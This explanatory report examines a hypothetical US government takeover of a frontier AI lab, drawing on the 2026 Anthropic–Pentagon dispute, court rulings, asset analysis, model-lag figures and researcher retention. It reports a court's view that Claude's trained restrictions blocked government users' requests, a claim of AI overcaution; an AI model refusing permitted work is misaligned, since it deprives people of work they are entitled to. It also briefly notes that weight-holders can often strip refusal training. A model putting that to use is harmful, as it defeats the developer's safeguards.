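# Consequences of a government takeover of a leading AI lab for investors, defence and the economy

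## What counts as a government takeover, and why the question arose in 2026

A government takeover of a leading AI company is any arrangement that gives a state the power to decide what the company builds or whom it serves. The state may buy the company, seize it, or leave it in private hands and give it orders. In the United States, the idea was speculative until February 2026. That month Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), told the AI company Anthropic that he might use a Korean War statute to compel it to supply its model, Claude, on the Pentagon's terms. He did not carry out the threat, but it started an argument about what a government would gain by taking such a company by force. Critics think it would gain less than it expected, because staff and investors would leave and the lead in AI would pass to someone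 else.

### What a frontier lab makes

A frontier lab is a company able to build AI models at or very near the frontier, the level of the most capable models that exist at a given time. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard counted three or four such labs in early 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps Elon Musk's xAI. jhallard, who spent years on the technical side of a frontier lab, grants that these companies resemble heavy industry. They need land, buildings, electricity and huge numbers of chips (known as compute), and they turn a raw material, data, into something on which other businesses build. But unlike a steel mill, which has one recipe, a lab has to find a new one for each generation of models, partly by luck.

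The lab's product is a large language model, trained on very large datasets until it can pick out patterns in language, answer questions and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks by itself. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who holds them can copy them like any other file. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit that Anthropic later brought, a model does not change by itself after delivery, and the lab cannot update it as a software firm updates a program. The lab has to train a new model to replace it. A state that obtains one model therefore still needs a working company to get the next.

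A lab can restrict the use of a model in three ways. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, which puts the refusal into the weights. It can run software alongside the model that detects and sometimes blocks harmful use. It can also write prohibitions into the contract. On Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, the monitoring software could not intervene, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the contract. So a government that objects to a lab's restrictions may be asking it to delete a clause or to retrain the model, which is a far larger demand.

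### Control, ownership and regulation

A government takes over a company when it takes control of it, whether or not it also acquires ownership. A government can dictate a company's product without owning any shares, although it can also own shares and leave every decision to the managers. Nationalisation is the narrower case in which the state takes both control and ownership.

Ordinary regulation is not a takeover. A regulator sets limits for every company of a certain kind, and each company chooses its own products and customers within those limits. For example, a Biden administration order, since rescinded, required AI developers to report on their training runs and safety tests. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, points out that the order relied on a much milder part of the Defense Production Act, the same statute Hegseth later threatened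 to use. Refusing to buy from a lab is not a takeover either, since any customer may do that.

The forms of state control run roughly from weak to strong as follows.

| Form | What the state can decide | Who owns the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Priority contract | The place of its own order in the queue | Private owners |
| Compelled change to a model | How the lab must alter a product | Private owners |
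| Licensing order | Which models the lab may release, or to whom | Private owners |
| Board seats | A share of the company's own decisions, including the choice of chief executive | Private owners |
| Minority stake | As much as the votes attached to the shares allow | Mostly private owners |
| Seizure of controlling shares | Whatever a majority of shareholders can decide | The state, with a private minority |
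| Full ownership | Everything, with no other shareholder to object | The state |

This ranking is only rough. A licensing order that covers every foreign customer may constrain a lab more than one seat on a large board, and a non-voting stake constrains it less than either. A priority contract is not a takeover, because the lab still decides what to make and who else may buy it. Forcing a lab to change a model counts as a takeover of at least that model. A licensing order counts as a takeover when officials direct a particular lab case by case, but it is regulation if every developer can get a licence by meeting published conditions.

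A state order compelling a lab to supply an existing model on the state's terms is a borderline case. It makes more sense to judge such an order by whether the state's power lasts than to apply the definition literally. Under a literal reading, any such order is a takeover, because the state has decided that the lab will serve a customer on conditions it had turned down, but so is every compulsory wartime order for steel. A single order for one finished model falls short of a takeover because the lab can still design its next model as it likes and its other customers are unaffected. If officials can repeat the order with each new model, or specify how the lab trains it, they are deciding what the lab builds, and that counts as a takeover.

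If a lab donates a tenth of its shares to a public fund that pays dividends to citizens, the state becomes a part-owner, but nobody in government can tell the lab what to do. This is not a takeover, and so not a nationalisation. It would be a takeover if the fund's votes could unseat the directors, or if the lab donated the shares to escape a threat that the state could renew.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

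American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could select and strike a target without a human decision. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new Pentagon platform, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails over the winter that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth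 issued a memorandum that put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Rozenshtein found the two threats hard to reconcile because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. The California court later made the same point.

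Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The designation became formal on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum supplied the case for it, was still emailing Amodei draft contract language on the morning of 4 March and telling him that they were "very close".

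None of this amounted to a takeover. The government distanced itself from the lab, and the Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems. But the government also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the lab's service, which raised the question of a takeover. Anthropic's later experience is evidence about coercion and blacklisting, and only indirectly about state control.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported. But on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference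 with the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, went against the government on nearly every claim. She held that it had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, in breach of the Fifth. She also found that the designation was arbitrary and went beyond what the statute allowed. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model that the Pentagon has deployed.

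Four weeks later, on 25 September, the other court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Neomi Rao joined the opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

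Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. The one before Lin concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The one before the Washington court, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, concerns manipulation by "any person", which covers a domestic supplier more easily. The judges also read the refusals differently. Lin found that in an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The Washington majority, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), was instead concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The rulings also conflict on the Constitution. According to Lin, the government punished Anthropic for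 its opinions, while according to Katsas, the Pentagon excluded a supplier that would not accept a term it considered essential.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words indicated that it had different threats in mind. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

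### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 and has extended it many times. The extension in force when Hegseth made his threat ran through September 2026, so any later order depends on another renewal. Rozenshtein distinguishes two powers in the act's first title. The first lets the president require a company to fill government orders before others, which agencies do routinely for both software and hardware. The second lets him require a company to accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for defence. The government has rarely used this broader power since the Korean War, and its exact limits are unclear.

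The main doubt is whether the Act lets the government demand a product that a company does not make. The text does not clearly say so, and the regulations by default let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. If the Pentagon demanded Claude without two of the contract's clauses, it could argue that the product was the same and only the terms of sale had changed. Anthropic could answer that it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the government has the slightly stronger argument because the allocation power is broad. An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and, if training choices count as expression, the order might also compel speech. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One magistrate judge refused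 to order Apple to help, though the FBI was relying on a weaker statute. A company that receives a formal order would probably comply under protest and go to court immediately, because disobeying is a crime.

None of these powers transfers a company's shares to the state. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A president who seized a frontier lab without a statute would be in roughly the same legal position as President Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. He had not relied on a statute, Congress had considered and rejected a similar seizure power five years earlier, and the majority held that his command of the armed forces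 did not give him the power to seize the mills. Justice Robert Jackson added, in a concurrence that later courts have relied on heavily, that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress itself could still pass a law authorising the seizure, but the Constitution would require the government to pay for what it took.

### The self-defeat argument

jhallard puts the legal questions to one side, on the assumption that a sufficiently determined government will change the law if it has to. The essay then follows an invented escalation. Officials first demand an existing model, then a newer one, then a version retrained to drop its refusals. The lab weakens under the strain, and they end up with board seats as the price of a financial rescue. Broken into premises, the argument runs:

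1. A lab's lead depends on people and on constant iteration. Much of what keeps it ahead is tacit knowledge, know-how that staff hold and use but have not written down, and each good model helps them build the next one faster.
2. Coercion slows both. Staff stop working late and start covering themselves with paperwork, a few senior researchers resign, and the reorganisation that follows takes up everyone else's time.
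3. The lead moves elsewhere: to domestic competitors, to foreign labs, or to open-weight models, which anyone may download and run.
4. Investors reprice the lab and then the whole sector, because they now see a risk that the state will requisition what they paid for. The lab finds it harder to raise the money that it has already promised to suppliers of compute.
5. Defence ends up with weaker AI, since the state controls a company that has fallen behind.
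6. The economy absorbs the shock, through the large technology companies that have invested in the lab and built data centres for it.

The claim that a takeover defeats itself rests on the first three premises, and it fails if any one of them does. The financial premise can come true without the others. In the essay's scenario, a public quarrel and some resignations frighten investors before the government has seized any chips. The defence premise requires more than one lab losing its lead. If the lead passes to another American company that is happy to sell to the Pentagon, the armed forces may lose little, and jhallard accepts that reliability matters more than being at the frontier for some military purposes.

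The essay is a thought experiment, and it includes the best objection to its own argument. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people breaks down under government pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee automated research starts to resemble a defence contractor, which governments know how to manage. On this view, a government that waits for this automation might gain control without the damage, so the essay's argument holds only while the researchers are hard to replace.

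People who want nationalisation do not all want what the Pentagon wanted. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) proposes that the state seize the AI companies without paying their owners, because he regards control of such a dangerous technology as a question of sovereignty. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, which would stretch it well beyond contracts and allocation. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership and "soft" nationalisation, by which he means equity stakes and profit-sharing like those Senator Bernie Sanders and some Trump officials have suggested. He argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches survive, and that competition does this better.

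The self-defeat argument does not settle the disagreement between Ackerman and Thierer. It applies to a government that wants to lead in AI and expects to get there by force. Ackerman wants the industry out of its owners' hands, and he could get that even if a confiscated lab fell behind. Thierer would oppose state ownership even if every researcher stayed.

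## What the state would acquire, and how quickly a seized model falls behind

Taking a lab by force might give the state a working model without the ability to make the next one. In an extreme case, officials would copy every file the lab owns to a government data centre overnight, but none of its staff would move with the files.

### A lab copied overnight

A state that copies a lab's model immediately has one exactly as good as the lab's, and the copy will be just as good a year later. The state needs chips to run it and engineers to keep the service up, but it does not need the people who trained it. Companies and hobbyists already run open-weight models without help from the developers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can host such a model privately, adapt it to particular tasks,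 and rely on it without fear that the developer will alter or withdraw it. A government holding a copied model would have the same advantages.

The state could also have its own engineers try to remove the model's refusals without the lab's help. According to AISI, people who hold a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse requests. The model might become less capable as a result. The lab in jhallard's story objects that researchers do not fully understand how this kind of training and a model's intelligence affect each other.

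Making the next model is much harder. The copied files include the training code, the data and the settings of past runs, so a competent government team could probably repeat the last run and produce a similar model. But the files would not contain most of the reasons for the lab's choices, and some of those choices never had good reasons. jhallard describes settings picked on a hunch and experiments whose success no one at the lab can explain. A record of what worked last time is of limited help in building a different model.

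Meta's experience suggests that hiring top researchers is not enough to catch up either. It recruited from DeepMind and OpenAI with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but by early 2026 it had still not rejoined the top American labs. jhallard argues that this is because a good team depends on a particular combination of researchers, leaders and resources. In the overnight copy scenario, the state would get none of the team.

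The original lab would still have its staff and its own copy of the files, so it would probably be one of the first to overtake the state. According to figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in early June and the stronger Fable 5.1 at the start of September. If officials had copied Fable 5 on the day it came out, Anthropic's customers would have had a better model than the state's in under three months.

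### The lab's assets one by one

A real takeover would probably involve the whole company, not just its files. The table below assumes that Congress has authorised the taking and the state pays for what it takes.

| Asset | Can the state take it? | Does it work without the staff? | How fast does it lose value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of released models | Yes, by copying them | Yes, with chips and operators | Within months, as rivals release better models |
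| Weights of unreleased models | Yes, by copying them | Mostly, though some may be unfinished | Somewhat later, because they start further ahead |
| Training code | Yes | Partly: repeating a run is easier than improving on it | Quickly, once methods change |
| Training data | Yes | Yes | Slowly for text and code, faster for user feedback |
| Owned compute | Yes | Yes, with another skilled team | Its share of the world total more than halves in a year |
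| Rented compute | Only the lease, unless the state also takes the owner's chips | Yes, with another skilled team | As the chips age, and entirely when the lease ends |
| Cash | Yes, but with little point | Yes | Quickly, measured against the cost of a leading model |
| Customer contracts | The lab's side only | No | At each renewal |
| Patents | It can already use them, for payment | Yes, but they reveal nothing new | Slowly |
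| Trade secrets | The written ones | Partly | As rivals make the same discoveries |
| Staff | No | Not applicable | As they leave |

The chips are the asset most like a steel mill, because a new operator could put them to use. jhallard estimates that another lab with the skill to run an existing data centre could do so within weeks, whereas new chip orders take months or years. But a fixed stock of chips quickly becomes a smaller share of the world's total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grows at the same rate, a lab that owns 10% of it and buys nothing more will own 4% a year later.

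Labs also rent much of their compute. *Anthropic's S-1* (Augment, June 2026) cites press reports of a planned deal, worth roughly $36 billion, in which a separate company would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. A state that seized Anthropic under such a deal would take over the lease and its payments. To own the chips, it would have to seize them from the other company, which would have its own lenders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion of cash on hand.

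Seizing cash makes little sense for a government that must pay compensation, because it would owe about as much as it took. The cost of building a leading model also rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), so cash that pays for one today would pay for at most half of one next year.

Contracts bind customers only until they expire, and the lab has to keep providing a service that people want to renew. Patents add almost nothing, because anyone can read them and federal law already lets the government use a patented invention without permission, leaving the owner to sue for payment. Trade secrets are worth more, but the Supreme Court has treated them as property since 1984, so the government would have to pay for them too. It also can take only what somebody has written down. The rest is tacit knowledge that is lost when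 staff leave, and the government can't make them stay or do their best work by seizing the lab.

### Three feedback loops

jhallard argues that an AI lab's lead comes mostly from three feedback loops, which turn a small advantage into a large one but can also turn a small setback into a large one.

One feedback loop begins when people choose the product with the best model. Their use of it supplies training data for the next model by showing which answers they prefer, where the model fails and what corrections they make. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training directly on user feedback as a possible advantage of closed labs over open-weight developers. This loop stops on the first day of the overnight copy because the copy has no customers. Civil servants and soldiers would use it, but they would supply fewer examples from a narrower range of work, and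 secrecy rules might keep some of those examples from the people training the model.

A government order can stop the loop even when the lab stays in private hands. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, it switched both models off for everyone. While the models were off, nobody outside the company generated feedback on them.

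In another loop, usage brings revenue, which supports a high valuation, which makes it easier to raise funds for compute and staff. A seized lab may lose its investors, but the state can replace this loop with public spending. This is the only part of the mechanism where a government might do better than the market, because it can keep paying through a bad year. jhallard replies that a lack of money rarely holds a lab back, and that public money brings audits and reporting duties that slow the work.

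jhallard considers the remaining loop the most important. Most of the daily work at a lab is writing software, so a better coding model helps the staff build the next model sooner. Staff at xAI reportedly used Claude for their own programming until Anthropic cut them off, which suggests that even a few weeks' difference in coding tools matters to a lab. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October 2026 share-sale filing as a business plan built on this loop, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to close it. The state would still have a good coding model after the overnight copy, so the loop would not stop for lack of tools. It would stop for lack of researchers to use them, unless the model could do the research by itself.

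If the state takes the whole company and most of the staff stay, all three loops continue, but more slowly. Some customers leave when a model is late, which reduces both the data and the revenue available for the next one. The slowdown is therefore likely to worsen.

### How long a lead lasts

Rivals catch up with a slowed lab after L/s months, where L is the lab's lead in months and s is the fraction by which its pace falls short of theirs. A lead of L months means that the best rival is now where the lab was L months ago. Each month the rivals make a month's worth of progress and the lab makes only 1 − s of a month's worth, so its lead shrinks by s months.

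The next table uses two figures for the lead. The first is three months, Raschka's December 2026 figure for closed models over the best open-weight model. The second is six and a half months, the midpoint of Epoch AI's October range for cybersecurity.

| Slowdown relative to rivals | Months until a three-month lead is gone | Months until a 6.5-month lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 65 |
| 30% | 10 | 22 |
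| 50% | 6 | 13 |
| 100% (a frozen model) | 3 | 6.5 |

How long the lead lasts depends far more on how much the lab slows (s) than on the size of its lead (L). Doubling the lead doubles the time, but a lab that slows by 10% keeps its lead ten times as long as one that stops altogether. The self-defeat argument is therefore strong against a state that seizes the files but loses the staff, and weak against one that slows the lab by only 10%, since much else can change in two and a half years.

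The lab would keep its lead for longer if it slowed down gradually. Suppose its shortfall rises steadily from zero to 30% over the first year and then stays there. The lab would lose 1.8 months of its lead in that year and the remaining 1.2 months over the next four months, so an open-weight model would catch up after 16 months instead of ten. Officials tracking the lab's progress would see very little wrong in the first six months.

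Because s compares the lab with its rivals, it also depends on what happens to them. If a takeover frightens investors away from every American lab, the domestic rivals slow down too, and the seized lab may keep its place among them. The seized lab would still lose ground to developers in China who do not rely on the same investors.

The lead over other American labs is shorter than three months, and sometimes there is none. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 169 and Google's best scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the state had frozen Anthropic's development then, OpenAI would already have been level with it. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had found that a gap of eight points corresponded to about four months, so Google was roughly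 six weeks behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174 in November, as Bogaart and colleagues report, five points above October's best. At the same rate, that is a lead of about ten weeks.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Raschka measures a model's lag as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high and the day the model's own weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level first, which gave Kimi a lag of 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had a lag of 177 days.

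Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Over the next 29 days it grew by 29 days, because a published model does not improve. A seized model would fall behind in the same way. Each new open-weight release shortens the lag again, so any single figure depends partly on when it is measured. Several major open-weight models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at release. If that range holds, an open-weight model as good as Fable 5.2 should appear between January and May 2027.

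The general lag of open models has both grown and shrunk. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which charts 324 open models and compares scores from Artificial Analysis, shows the gap peaking near ten months around December 2024 and narrowing to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and later reported four months for models released since January 2026.

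Cybersecurity is the field with the most separate measurements. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index built from security tests. The best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That is between the scores of GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models, the best of which had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

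In its own tests, AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on simulated computer networks, including one that requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the 32-step network it got only as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

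The newest figure comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, which found that the gap had "broadly held". On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Kimi was therefore about five months behind at hacking when its weights came out, compared with about two months on Raschka's general index.

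Open-weight models do not always lag most in cybersecurity. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 and found its overall ability similar to that of a closed model from December 2025 and its hacking ability similar to that of one from February 2026. That puts it about six months behind in general ability and four in cybersecurity. A reasonable range for L is two to seven months, and a single precise figure for the lead over open-weight models would be misleading.

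### Why the calculation may mislead

The most obvious gap in these figures is that they compare only released models. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A state that took over a lab would get those models too. If the best private model is two months ahead of the public one, a three-month lead becomes five. Rivals would then need five months to match a frozen model and 17 to catch a lab slowed by 30%. The private models would help the state less against other American labs, which also hold models back. Chinese developers do the same, at least briefly. Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and published its weights twelve days later.

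The lags are also averages over many tests, which can hide a large difference on the hardest ones. In July, a joint British and American assessment, summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski, tested the earlier Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser. The most capable closed models achieved full control, the most severe outcome, on about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 finished one attempt in ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. A government that cared mainly about such tasks would keep its advantage for longer than a general index implies.

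The measured lag also depends on whether a test's questions are public. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, probably because developers can train towards a public test, on purpose or by accident. The gap may be wider still in practical work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own offices, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports, and Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. These results suggest that a seized model would stay ahead of open-weight models for somewhat longer than Raschka's three months.

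A seized model would remain useful for tasks that do not require the best model. An agency could use it to translate documents or sort applications for years, even as rivals released better ones. But the state has little reason to seize a lab for such tasks, because it can download an open-weight model for free and run it on its own computers. Interconnects describes a market in which some people pay for the most intelligent model available, while costs fall sharply for any task that an open model can manage. In AISI's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

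## Whether staff would leave and research would slow

How long a seized lab keeps its lead depends mainly on how much its work slows down, which depends mostly on what the staff do. Critics of a takeover expect staff to start trying a little less hard, setting off a chain of events that eventually delays new models.

### How a lab would slow down

In jhallard's invented story, the government compels the lab to retrain a model so that it stops refusing military requests. The staff comply, but with less effort and more paperwork, so the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important people then leave within a month. Senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as their developers intend, probably leave first, because the order affects their work most directly and many of them can afford to give up their remaining shares.

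If staff left during the reorganisation, their colleagues would have to run systems they did not fully understand, and delays would spread to teams the government's order did not cover. After a financial rescue, the government would also want the lab to do more classified work, which only staff with a security clearance could see. This would divide the staff into groups that could not talk freely to each other. New models would come out late, the lab's shares would lose value, and the people who joined for the money would leave too.

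Each stage would leave its own evidence, and each could also have a more innocent cause.

| Stage | What would count as evidence | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort | Government work takes longer than similar commercial work | The task is unfamiliar |
| Key resignations | Departures rise above the usual rate, mainly in the affected teams | A rival raises its offers |
| Reorganisation | Teams that lost nobody also miss deadlines | The company is growing too fast |
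| Clearance rules | Researchers wait for approval, or two groups repeat the same work | The lab is guarding secrets from rivals |
| Slower releases | The lab loses ground to rivals on the same tests | A training run fails, or chips arrive late |

Outsiders can observe little beyond resignations and releases, and resignations are hard to interpret without knowing how many people normally leave. Jackson (2025) reported in *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. *#2 AI Labs* gives the same figure for Anthropic, and 78% for DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta.

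Anthropic's figure implies that about 11% of staff leave each year. At that rate, a group of 200 core researchers would lose about 21 people a year, or nearly two a month, even without any dispute. If they left independently, three or more would leave in about one month out of four. The three or four departures in a month that jhallard describes would therefore be weak evidence by themselves. Several such months in a row, with most of the departures from teams doing the government's work, would be much stronger evidence.

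### How easily researchers can leave

Most leading American labs are in California, where an employer cannot stop its staff from joining a competitor. A rule dating from 1872 voids almost any contract that restrains someone from practising a lawful profession, and since 2024 it has explicitly covered contracts signed in other states. People who leave still may not take trade secrets with them. The rule is unusually generous to employees. According to Fortune (2025), Google DeepMind, which is based in London, makes some researchers wait six to 12 months before they join a rival and pays their salaries during that time.

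Without such a clause, staff can change employers within days. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, announced on 27 July 2026 that she was leaving because she was exhausted. Two days later, she was reported to have joined OpenAI to lead its research on AI that improves itself. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Thinking Machines had lost four co-founders within a year. No government had threatened that company, so high turnover among senior people is partly normal for the industry.

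Congress could make leaving harder, since federal law can override California's. There is a wartime precedent from 1943, when the War Manpower Commission restricted workers in essential industries from changing jobs without a release. Such a rule could keep researchers from working elsewhere, but it could not make them have good ideas, and it would discourage new people from joining.

Immigration status gives the government more immediate leverage. jhallard writes that "a meaningful share" of lab staff are on visas such as the H-1B, for skilled workers, or the O-1, for people of extraordinary ability, but gives no figure. The nearest public figures, from the think tank MacroPolo, show where AI researchers took their first degrees. Among those at American institutions who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022, 38% took them in China and 37% in the United States. Many of the foreign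 graduates have since become permanent residents or citizens, so the share on visas must be well below the 63% who took their first degrees abroad.

Researchers on work visas would find it harder to resign in protest. H-1B workers who quit usually have 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. But they can move to another American lab fairly easily, because they may start work as soon as the new lab files a petition. O-1 holders have to wait for approval. As jhallard suggests, officials could delay or speed up these petitions to steer researchers towards labs they favour. That might keep some researchers at a seized lab, but it might also persuade them to leave for Canada or Britain.

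Clearance rules would affect more people than visa rules, since the government normally grants security clearances only to citizens. A permanent resident who has worked at a lab for years would be excluded. The damage would depend on what officials classified. A defence contractor can keep a small cleared team for its secret projects while everyone else works normally. But if officials classified the training of the lab's main model, they would shut out many of the people who know how to train it.

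A state-owned AI lab would not have to use civil-service pay scales, which could not compete with pay at OpenAI. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, has paid its chief executive about $10 million a year. Fortune reported that some top researchers at OpenAI earned more than that, and the company also offered retention bonuses of over $2 million and extra shares worth $20 million or more to keep people from leaving for a start-up. The harder problem is that many core researchers are already worth tens of millions of dollars or more, and jhallard thinks they care more about the lab's mission, their standing and interesting problems than about another million.

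### Letters and resignations

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a dispute that did not involve a government. Within days, more than 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* put the company's staff at 770, so more than nine in ten had signed. Altman returned five days after his dismissal.

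The OpenAI staff letter is good evidence that a lab's staff can act together quickly, but weaker evidence that they would leave a seized lab. Microsoft had offered everyone a job, so the signatories risked little. They also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Staff at a seized lab would need another company willing to hire them all at once, and a company with large federal contracts might hesitate. Because OpenAI's board gave in, nobody learned how many would have left.

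Many more employees usually sign protest letters than resign. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned over it. The protest, mostly by employees who stayed, led Google not to renew the contract.

The 2026 dispute followed a similar pattern. By 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline, more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter urging their companies to refuse the terms Anthropic had refused. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic's lawsuit in a court brief. OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February deadline. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned on 7 March, saying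 the company had not thought hard enough about surveillance and lethal autonomy.

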